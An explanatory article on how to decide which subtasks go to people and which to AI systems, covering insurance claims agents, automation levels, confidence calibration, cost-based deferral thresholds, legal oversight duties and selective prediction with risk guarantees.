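# Deciding which subtasks go to people and which to AI systems

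## What does it mean to delegate a subtask to an AI, or to a person?

To delegate a subtask is to give another party the work and the authority to carry it out. When people and AI systems work together, either can delegate to the other. For example, a lawyer gives a language model a contract to summarise, and a ride-hailing company's software assigns trips to drivers. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked since 1951 which parts of a job a machine should do. Computer scientists study a narrower problem, in which an algorithm either answers each case or passes it to a person. Both questions apply to AI agents, which carry out long jobs by taking many actions in a row.

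### One insurance claim

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours and the owner claims 250 Australian dollars for spoiled food. Since July 2025, the insurer Allianz has sent claims like this through seven AI agents. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a planner agent starts the work and a cyber agent monitors data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent checks that there was a storm, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the payment. An audit agent summarises the results for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The agents finish their work in less than five minutes.

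Allianz divides the work between people and software differently in other tools. In German pet insurance, software reads the invoice, compares it with the policy and settles the claim, but passes it to a human expert when uncertain. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the share of fully automated claims was 49.7% for 2025. According to Allianz, a third tool, Insurance Copilot, only flags facts and makes recommendations, which the claims handler verifies before making the final decision.

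In Australia, a person makes the decision to pay a small, routine claim, while in Germany software makes it about half the time. Allianz reports the speed of both systems but no error rate for either, so outsiders can't tell which division of work between people and software is better.

These examples cover most of the possible arrangements. The AI can decide alone, advise a person who decides, or pass the case to a person. Passing the case on is called deferral, or escalation when an agent does it in the middle of a longer job. A person who already has a case can also give part of it to the AI, as when a handler dealing with a flooded house asks it to summarise a surveyor's report. Routing is the general name for assigning each incoming case or subtask to one of several possible workers.

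Which arrangement people want and which works best are separate questions. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked Americans on a crowd-work site how they would want each of 100 tasks done: by a human only, by a human with AI assisting, by AI with a human assisting, or by AI only. The second option was the most popular, and no task's average answer favoured full automation. Each average came from about five people who barely agreed with one another, so a near-unanimous vote for any option was unlikely, and the survey predates ChatGPT. Still, one of the most disputed tasks was breaking up with a romantic partner, a disagreement that data on accuracy would not resolve.

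### Three decisions that look like one

Before the first Australian claim arrived, the designers had to divide the job into subtasks, and they separated checking the weather from checking for fraud. This division constrained every later decision. If they had combined checking for fraud and calculating the payout into one subtask, for example, one party would have had to be good at both.

A second decision is who does each part, and a third is who makes that assignment. In Australia the designers assigned the parts once, for all claims. In Germany the software makes the assignment claim by claim, sending a case to a person when it is uncertain. With the flooded house, the handler makes the assignment. These assigners need different knowledge. A handler who is excellent at judging claims may still be poor at judging when the software gets them wrong, and handing work over well depends on the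 second skill. It is a form of metaknowledge, the knowledge of what one can and cannot do, extended to another person or system.

The three decisions are also separate when a request is vague. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that whoever receives a broad objective may have to break it down further, and so takes over some of the work of dividing the task. They also insist that delegation involves transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing a task. By that definition, the Australian payout agent has the subtask of working out a sum, but Allianz has not delegated the payment decision to it.

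### From whole functions to single cases

The habit of asking which tasks should go to people and which to machines goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It contained eleven short statements comparing the two. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them in full. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what was relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate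 whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator.

Fitts and his co-authors qualified their division of tasks between people and machines with the remark that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They were right to do so, because long-term storage of information, which they assigned to people, is now one of the clearest advantages machines have.

Critics objected that the list ignores tasks that both parties do well or that neither does well. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the question of who does what, arguing that a machine that takes over a function creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function where the machine outperforms the person. That seems a fair description of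 what designers have done, but it is an incomplete guide to the next decision, because a machine that outperforms people on average over a whole function may still do worse than them on some recognisable part of it.

One solution was to treat automation as a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale runs from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. The middle levels are the most interesting, such as a computer that proposes an action and waits for approval. Engineers in the same field also distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on one task at the same time, from trading control, where one of them takes over the task completely. An AI that advises a claims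 handler is sharing control, while one that defers to the handler is trading it by handing over the claim.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) described the traditional approach to automation as binary, with each task assigned to either the human or the machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It allows different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The Australian claims system fits this framework well, because software does nearly all of the gathering and analysing while a person chooses the action.

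A second solution was to let the assignment change during the work. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), several of whom did the original work, trace this "adaptive automation" through the 1980s and a US Navy research programme on cockpits. The machine would take over part of the work when signals from the operator's brain, heart and eyes showed overload. An assistant for Apache helicopter pilots let them negotiate with the automation over who did which flight task. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that research still concentrated on matters such as role assignment, delegation and shared understanding, with little on how teams improve over the long term.

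Adaptive automation reacts mainly to the state of the person, while machine learning research also considered the properties of the case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) argues that automating a task includes deciding which instances of it to automate, a decision the field had mostly skipped. In its medical example, doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of cases. Having an algorithm handle every case lowered the rate to 4%, and optimally splitting the cases between the algorithm and the doctors lowered it to about 3.5%. That last half point came from dividing the cases better between the same algorithm and the same doctors, and it is a third as large as the gain from full automation.

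### What a good split requires

The choice between a person and an AI depends on some signal of who is likely to be right, usually the AI's stated confidence. Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good that confidence is. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures.

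An imaginary claims system decides 100 claims, gets 80 right, and assigns 80% confidence to every decision. Its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which claims a person should see, because the 20 wrong decisions have the same score as the right ones.

The second assigns 99% confidence to 60 claims and gets 56 right, or about 93%. It assigns 90% confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 right, or 60%. It is badly overconfident, but its confidence still gives some indication of where its errors are, because it is wrong more often on the claims it is less sure of.

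The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick at random one claim that the system got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The second system has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. In 56 × 16 = 896 of them the right answer has the higher confidence, and 608 are ties, so

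$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{896 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 608}{1600} = 0.75.$$

The first system has nothing but ties and scores 0.5, which is chance. A perfect ranking would score 1.

Overconfidence is harmful when the cut-off is fixed. If the AI keeps any claim it rates above 85%, the second system keeps all 100, including its errors. With enough past claims whose outcomes are known, this is fairly easy to fix by replacing "99%" with 93% and "90%" with 60%, leaving the ranking unchanged. Relabelling can't fix the first system, because it has no ranking to preserve.

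An average can also hide bad calibration. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred language models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they chose to escalate. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, this self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments, and these errors canceled out in the average. Anyone who set a threshold for loans based on the average would have sent people many cases that the model could handle.

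Now add a human claims handler to the second system. The numbers are again invented.

| AI's stated confidence | Claims | AI right | Handler right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 56 | 52 | 59 |
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 32 | 36 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 84 | 95 |

If the AI keeps the 99% claims and defers the rest, its coverage, the share of cases it handles itself, is 60%. Its selective risk, the error rate on those cases, is 4 in 60, or about 7%, down from 20% when it handled everything. The AI gets 56 of its 60 claims right and the handler gets 32 of the other 40, so the pair gets 88 right, more than the AI's 80 or the handler's 84 alone. When a pair performs better together than either party does alone, this is called complementarity, a definition that *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) traces through the research literature.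 If the first system had chosen the 40 claims to defer, it would have had to pick them at random, and the pair would have averaged about 82 right, fewer than the handler alone.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property, so a pair that scores 85 here has it just as much as one that scores 94. The definition also leaves out labour. A split that scored 83, one point below the handler alone, might be well worth having if it freed the handler from 60 of every 100 claims.

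The last column of the table gives the oracle assignment, in which every claim goes to a party that gets it right, if there is one. It would score 95, which is the upper limit for any assignment, but nobody can carry it out because it requires knowing the answers beforehand. The better party alone scores 84, so perfect assignment would get 11 more claims right. The confidence rule achieved 4 of those 11. Learning to defer, in which an algorithm learns from past cases when a particular person would do better, is meant to achieve more.

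The best score that routing can achieve depends on whether the person and the AI make different mistakes. If the handler had also been right on every claim that the AI got right, the oracle would have scored 84 too, and no routing rule could have helped. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models this as a correlation between human and machine errors. *Tree-Based Formalization* relays the sensible advice to look for a concrete source of difference before expecting any gain. Being able to telephone the customer gives a handler information that the software lacks, whereas reading the same three documents may not.

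The oracle is an upper limit only for methods that assign each case to either a person or an AI system. When people and AI systems exchange information, they can reach an answer that neither had proposed, and may then do better than any such assignment.

### Agents that do not stop to ask

Software that processes a claims queue has only a few points at which it might hand work to a person, and they are easy to see, whereas an agent that works for hours on a computer has one at every step. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write that each tool call, response or committed change contains an implicit decision to go ahead rather than ask. An agent that takes 100 actions without asking a question has made 100 such decisions, and its user may not have noticed any of them.

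Errors accumulate quickly over many steps. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time will complete 100 actions without an error only 37% of the time, if errors are independent and nothing catches them. Real agents do notice and undo some of their mistakes, so this figure overstates the danger for reversible steps like drafting an email, but not for irreversible ones like sending it. If the agent asked before every action, the person would be doing much of the work that the agent was supposed to take over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju weigh the harm of an error against the burden of an interruption to derive a confidence level below which the agent should ask.

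Agents also delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues use the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current models comply with most requests that don't trigger a safety rule. In a chain of agents, a small misreading by the first can therefore reach the last without anyone questioning it.

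How often an agent should ask is partly up to its designers. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example uses the same model, tools and request at every level, and the request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. A user acting as a collaborator does the data analysis, leaves the reading to the agent, and can take over the agent's work at any moment. A user acting as a consultant can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but cannot take control.

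*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, has adopted the five levels. At its fourth level, approver, the agent consults the user only in risk scenarios that someone has specified in advance. Ordinary software can enforce this rule for some actions, for example by blocking every payment above a set sum until a person approves it. But for a scenario such as "the customer may be vulnerable", the agent itself has to recognise that the scenario has arisen, and if it doesn't, it carries on without asking.

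## How should difficulty, cost and risk decide who does a subtask?

One way to decide whether an AI should keep a case is to compare the expected cost of a mistake (its probability multiplied by its cost) with the cost of asking a person. The comparison needs only three or four numbers, but they leave out some considerations that matter to people.

### The basic threshold

Suppose the AI has a probability $p$ of getting a case right, an error that nobody catches costs $w$, and passing the case to a person costs $c$, mostly in that person's time. Suppose also that the person is always right. Keeping the case then has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$, while passing it on costs $c$ for certain. Passing it on is cheaper when

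$$(1-p)w > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1-\frac{c}{w}.$$

If asking a person costs $c = 5$ and an error costs $w = 20$, the AI should hand over any case that it has less than a 75% chance of getting right. If an error costs 500, the threshold rises to 99%. If asking costs more than an error, the threshold is negative and the AI should never ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, and they use the result to judge whether language models escalate when they should. They also prove that a constant bias in the confidence raises the cost. The increase depends on the stakes. If asking costs 5 and an error costs 20, an AI that is overconfident by 10 percentage points will treat a 65% chance of being right as 75% and keep the case, at an expected cost of 7. If an error costs 500,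 the same AI will keep cases that it has only an 89% chance of getting right, at an expected cost of 55.

In this model, the correct answer is by definition whatever the person would have decided. That makes sense for film recommendations, since viewers are the authority on which film they prefer, but less sense for loans, because a lender can approve a loan that the borrower never repays.

### When the person can be wrong

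Now let the person be right with probability $q$. Passing the case on costs $c$ plus the expected cost of the person's own errors, $(1-q)w$. The AI should pass it on when

$$(1-p)w > c + (1-q)w, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < q-\frac{c}{w}.$$

This is equivalent to $(q-p)w > c$, which means that the person's advantage in accuracy, multiplied by the cost of an error, has to exceed the cost of asking. Here is the calculation for a task that the AI gets right 80% of the time and a person gets right 90% of the time, with $c = 5$.

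| Cost of an error | Threshold | Expected cost if the AI keeps it | Expected cost if the person takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 4 | 7 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 100 | 55 |

The AI should keep the task in the first case and pass it on in the second. But if the person is right only 75% of the time, the threshold stays below 0.75 however high the stakes, so the AI should still keep the task. Higher stakes favour whichever party is more accurate, and that may be the AI. Anyone who defends giving such a decision to a person has to show that the person is more accurate, or give a reason other than accuracy.

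Assuming that the person never makes mistakes can also raise costs. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on a task where an error costs 500. The first formula gives a threshold of 99%, so the task goes to a person. If that person is right 90% of the time, the expected cost rises from 25 to 55.

Both probabilities have to refer to the same kind of case. The hypothetical claims handler in the previous section was right on 84% of all claims but only 80% of those the AI was unsure about, where the AI was right 60% of the time. Giving those claims to the handler made the pair more accurate, but with $c = 5$ it saves money only if an error costs more than 25. If an error costs 20, letting the AI decide every claim is cheapest, even though it leads to more mistakes. An insurer that cares about both accuracy and expense therefore has to put a price on errors before choosing.

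The cost of asking also varies. When reviewers are scarce, spending time on one case leaves them less for others, so $c$ should include the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

### Difficulty is not one scale

To use the formula, someone has to estimate $p$, and how hard the task would be for a person is a poor guide to it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading AI models as "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

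AI agents' success rates can vary widely within one workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents affect AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

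Success was 11 points lower on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, but it differed by 54 points between these two kinds of work. Differences in length may explain some of the 54-point gap. Still, the number of hours a task would take a person is, alone, a poor guide to whether an agent could do it. If the threshold were 0.65, as in the first row of the table above, an agent should keep the monitoring and hand off the serving code. A manager who applied the 46% average to both would take the monitoring away from the agent as well.

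These rates also depend on what people choose to delegate. The 46% was up from 23% in March, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices of task could both explain the rise. Choice alone could double the rate. Suppose agents finish 23 of 100 tasks, and researchers then stop delegating 50 of the ones that failed. The success rate rises to 46% with the same agents. This is an extreme case, since the models did improve between March and October, but a success rate on delegated tasks is not an estimate of $p$ for a task that people have so far been unwilling to delegate.

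### Errors that someone can catch or undo

The cost $w$ applies to an error that nobody catches. Many errors are caught, and the damage from the rest depends largely on two properties of the task. Tomašev and colleagues define verifiability by how difficult and costly it is to validate a result, and reversibility by how far its effects can be undone. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is much more verifiable than open-ended research, and flagging a database entry is much easier to reverse than a financial trade.

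Both properties can be put into the formula by replacing $w$ with the average cost of an error after checking. Suppose an uncaught error costs 500, but an automatic test catches 95% of errors, and redoing the work after a caught error costs 10. The average error then costs

$$0.05 \times 500 + 0.95 \times 10 = 34.5.$$

With $c = 5$ and $q = 0.9$, the threshold falls from 0.89 to about 0.76. The AI that is right 80% of the time should now keep the task it previously had to pass on, even though neither the AI nor the person has become more accurate. This assumes that the test catches both parties' errors equally well.

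If every failure is obvious, the threshold can be much lower still. Suppose a programming task would take a person three hours, while instructing an agent and looking at its result would take them 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task anyway. Trying the agent first saves time on average when its chance of success is above 20/180, or about 11%, so even the serving code, at 25%, is worth a try. This calculation doesn't hold if failures are hard to spot, because the person may then spend an hour finding a fault, or miss it. The Rundown AI reports that some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop". Time spent sorting through poor output has to be counted in those 20 minutes.

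Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a subtask only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator splits the subtask further until the available checks, such as automated tests or formal proofs, can verify each piece. This should work well for much of programming. It seems less promising for a legal argument or a research plan, which can be bad even if each piece passes its check.

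A subtask can also be split at the point where it becomes hard to undo. The Rundown AI relates an example from Anthropic in which the AI model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A mistake before deployment would have wasted some computing time, but after deployment other people's work would have depended on the result, so asking one question at that point is more useful than asking many during the diagnosis.

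### What the formula captures

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics that are relevant to delegation. About half can be expressed as a probability or a cost, as this table shows.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of steps and sophistication of the reasoning | Affects $p$ and $q$ |
| Criticality | Importance of the task and severity of failure | $w$ |
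| Uncertainty | Ambiguity about the surroundings, inputs or chance of success | Affects $p$ and $q$, and how well anyone can estimate them |
| Duration | Time the task takes, from an instant to weeks | Partly in $c$ |
| Cost | Money or computing needed | Absent, but easy to subtract from $c$ |
| Resource requirements | Tools, data access and human skills needed | Absent; limits who can do the task at all |
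| Constraints | Operational, ethical and legal limits | Absent; rules out some options in advance |
| Verifiability | Ease of checking the result | Lowers the average cost of an error |
| Reversibility | Ease of undoing the effects | Lowers the average cost of an error |
| Contextuality | Amount and sensitivity of the background information needed | Partly in $p$; privacy is absent |
| Subjectivity | Extent to which success is a matter of preference | Absent; makes "right" hard to define |

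Subjectivity is the hardest factor to fit into the formula. If a customer asks for a compelling logo, there may be no fact about whether the AI got it right until the customer has seen it. Tomašev and colleagues say such tasks typically need a person to specify what is valued and give repeated feedback. The customer takes part because their taste is the standard, even if the AI is the better designer.

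They also point out that deciding whether to delegate takes effort. If a task is sufficiently minor, short and predictable, negotiating and checking take more effort than the task is worth, and it's better to just do it. For example, an agent shouldn't have to work out whether to delegate each time it renames a file.

Lubars and Tan start from what people want. Their framework has four factors, each with several components that they measured by asking people to agree or disagree with statements:

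- Motivation covers enjoyment of the task, the wish to learn it, and its value to the person.
- Difficulty covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skills required, and confidence in human ability.
- Risk covers the need to hold someone accountable, the chance of failure in an unpredictable situation, and the impact of failure.
- Trust covers confidence in the machine's ability, the need for it to explain itself, and the belief that it will act in line with one's interests and values.

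Risk and the machine's ability correspond closely to $w$ and $p$. Confidence in human ability corresponds to $q$, and effort to $c$. Motivation has no obvious counterpart, and neither does the belief that the machine shares one's values, which concerns the machine's goals and not only how often it succeeds.

Motivation can lead people to prefer the opposite of what the formula implies. Respondents rated reading bedtime stories to their child as less risky than scheduling an important business meeting, and thought the machine about equally able at both. Yet on a scale from 1 (a human only) to 4 (AI only), they rated the story 1.8 on average and the meeting 3, probably because they were more motivated to read the story (4.8 out of 5) than to schedule the meeting (2.6). These averages are rough. The formula can account for motivation if $c$ is negative for a task that the person would pay to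 do. With $c = -5$, $q = 0.9$ and $w = 20$, the threshold is 1.15, so the task always goes to the person.

Across all tasks, trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking an expert. No component of risk had a significant correlation after a correction for the number of comparisons. This can be consistent with the formula, even though the formula gives great weight to the harm from an error. Higher stakes favour the person on some tasks and the AI on others, depending on who is more accurate, so even rational respondents might show no overall correlation. The survey can't show whether respondents reasoned that way, because it measured stated preferences and, as Lubars and Tan acknowledge, didn't consider actual human or machine performance.

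### High stakes and shared mistakes

The formula is for choosing between two parties, but for an important decision you can pay for both. In the earlier example, the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right 75% of the time, and an error costs 500, so using the AI alone has an expected cost of 100. Alternatively, both could answer the same yes-or-no question separately, at a cost of 5 for the person, and disagreements could go to a senior expert who costs 40 and is always right.

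If their errors are independent, they disagree on 35% of cases and are both wrong on 5%. The expected cost is

$$5 + 0.35 \times 40 + 0.05 \times 500 = 44,$$

less than half that of the AI alone. So a person who is less accurate than the AI can still be well worth consulting. But suppose the person is wrong on every case that the AI gets wrong, and on a few more. They now disagree on only 5% of cases and are both wrong on 20%. The expected cost is $5 + 2 + 100 = 107$, and consulting the person has made things slightly worse. Neither $p$ nor $q$ has changed between the two calculations. What changed was the overlap between their mistakes, which the threshold formula ignores.

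Mistakes can also be correlated across cases. Twenty claims handlers will usually make different errors, whereas one AI model may misread the same clause in every policy. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if too many tasks go to similar parties, their failures become correlated and can cascade. The formula adds up costs case by case, so it doesn't account for the added harm when a thousand identical errors happen on the same morning rather than being scattered.

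Averages are also a bad guide to irreversible harm. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 50,000 dollars as equal to a certain loss of 500. That works for a large insurer, whose losses average out over many claims, but not for a family that would lose its house. Higher stakes also push the threshold so close to 100% that it is hard to tell whether the AI meets it. With an infallible person, $c = 5$ and $w = 5{,}000$, the AI should keep a case only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be right, and telling 99.9% from 99% takes many hundreds of past cases of the same kind. For an action that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database, always requiring a person's approval is probably safer than using a threshold that relies on the AI's confidence.

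### Responsibility and the law

The formula gives an error the same weight whoever makes it. The people affected may disagree, because they want someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation between people traditionally links authority with responsibility, and that without an equivalent for AI, it is unclear who is morally and legally to blame. This is a reason to put a named person in charge even where the AI is more accurate. It is a good reason only if that person has the time, information and authority to reject the AI's decisions, since someone who approves 400 an hour takes on the blame without preventing many errors.

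For some subtasks, the law requires that people be able to oversee the AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

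Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system that decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to people could satisfy it. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exemptions for police, migration and border control. The AI can't decide alone where that duty applies, however high $p$ is. Other laws can add duties, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

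### Loosening oversight in stages

For a new system, nobody knows $p$ well enough to set a threshold. One answer is to have a person check everything at first and relax the checks as evidence comes in. Utah is trying this in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue a patient's first acne prescription from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

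A physician who approves prescriptions in advance can stop a bad one before it reaches the patient. Reviewing afterwards can only correct the prescription, so it depends on the harm being small or reversible. That is more reasonable for a skin cream than for chemotherapy, though a patient may have used the wrong cream for days by then. Reviewing a weekly sample leaves most individual errors uncorrected and mainly shows whether the error rate is rising.

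In the first stage, the physician's checks protect patients and also show how good the AI is. If the AI is very good, approving all 100 prescriptions might look wasteful under the threshold formula, but without the checks nobody would know how good it is.

A hundred patients can reveal only fairly common errors. An AI that makes a serious mistake with 3% of patients has about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 without one. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, it has about a 61% chance of getting through all 500. A clean record therefore justifies less checking where the worst plausible mistake is a rash, but would justify a much smaller reduction for a drug that can kill.

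A company that pays for checks while its patients suffer the errors has a reason to check too little. Suppose an error does 500 dollars of harm but costs the company only 20. With $c = 5$ and $q = 0.9$, the company would set the threshold at 0.65 when it should be 0.89. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) partly corrects this in the pilot. The twelve-month agreement forbids the company to disclaim, in its terms of service, legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm resulting from the AI's outputs. A patient still has to notice the harm and pursue the claim, so the company may bear less than the full cost.

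## How can a system set aside the cases it is likely to get wrong?

The threshold formulas require the probability that the AI is right about each case, but few systems estimate it reliably enough for users to take the number literally. Selective prediction, which lets a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, doesn't require calibrated probabilities. It only needs discrimination, meaning that the model's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

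### Coverage, risk and ten predictions

A selective predictor has a model $f$ that gives an answer $f(x)$ to each case $x$, a score $s(x)$ for its confidence in that answer, and a threshold $\tau$. The score and the threshold define a selector $g$, which equals 1 if the system keeps the case and 0 if it sets the case aside:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

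Let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are then

$$\phi=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad R=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{\phi},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. Because of the division by $\phi$, whatever happens to the cases set aside has no effect on selective risk.

Suppose someone ranks ten predictions from most to least confident, checks them, and finds errors at ranks 5, 8 and 10.

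| Predictions kept | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 or fewer | up to 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Top 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Top 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| Top 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| Top 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| Top 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| All 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. It stays at zero up to 40% coverage, then jumps at each error and falls slightly with each right answer. With thousands of predictions the jumps would be too small to see. A perfect ranking would keep the curve at zero up to 70% coverage, while a random one would keep it around 30% throughout. Researchers often summarise the curve by its average height, called AURC (0.13 here), or by a variant called AUGRC that counts undetected errors as a share of all predictions. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage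 Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) describes both.

The best point on the curve depends on the costs. Suppose that referring a case to a person costs 5 and that the person is always right. If an error costs 12, keeping seven predictions is cheapest, at 27 (15 for three referrals and 12 for one error). If an error costs 20, keeping four and referring six is cheaper, at 30 rather than 35. Keeping five is never best, because keeping seven leads to the same single error with two fewer referrals.

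### Chow's rule and the risk–coverage trade-off

C. K. Chow worked out the cost-based choice in 1957 for character-recognition machines, and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule is to reject a case (give no answer) when the probability of the most likely answer is below a fixed cut-off. The best cut-off is $1-c/w$, the first formula of the previous section. Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are correct, the error rate can be calculated from the pattern of rejections alone, without checking the answers. For example, 100 kept cases that each have a 97% chance of being right should contain about three errors.

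Chow's analysis assumed that the probabilities were fully known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes several thresholds, tied to the different classes. For example, a claims system that is overconfident only when it approves a claim needs a higher confidence threshold for approvals than for refusals.

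Costs can be as hard to pin down as probabilities. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a car's autopilot, where it is hard to assign a cost to handing control back to the driver. The alternative is to set the highest acceptable selective risk and keep as many cases as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. In the ten-prediction example, a limit of 15% would mean keeping seven predictions.

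El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk–coverage trade-off and asked which combinations of risk and coverage any system could achieve, especially with zero errors. Suppose an insurer knows that one of 1,000 candidate rules decides every claim correctly. It discards every rule that gets a past claim wrong, and decides a new claim only if all the remaining rules agree on it. The correct rule is always among them, so the decision is certain to be right. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other zero-error method can have higher coverage, and that the share of undecided cases is roughly inversely proportional to the number of past cases.

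This result holds only if the list of possible rules is finite and includes a perfect one. With infinitely many candidates, such as all the straight lines that could separate two kinds of points, there are some data for which a method can avoid all errors only by rejecting every case. Real claims and X-rays also contain ambiguities that no rule resolves, so practical systems have to accept some risk.

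### A threshold with a guarantee

Choosing a threshold because it meets the target on past cases is unreliable when there are few cases above it. In the ten-prediction example, the top four answers were all correct, but this is weak evidence. A system that gets half of such cases wrong would still get four in a row right about 6% of the time.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, allows for luck of this kind. The user chooses a target risk and a small probability $\delta$ of missing it. The procedure is then:

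1. Collect $m$ cases with known answers that the model did not train on, and sort them by confidence.
2. Try a threshold near the middle, and count the errors $e$ among the $n$ cases that it keeps.
3. Calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given so few errors. This upper limit $b$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{k},\qquad k=\lceil\log_2 m\rceil.$$

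4. If $b$ is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat $k$ times, halving the range of the search each time.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing $e$ errors or fewer if the true error rate were $b$. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ compensates for the greater chance that a threshold passes by luck when $k$ are tried.

With a single threshold and $\delta=0.05$, four right answers out of four give $b=53\%$, which isn't enough to rule out a system that is wrong half the time. To guarantee a risk of at most 2%, the threshold would have to keep at least 149 cases with no errors.

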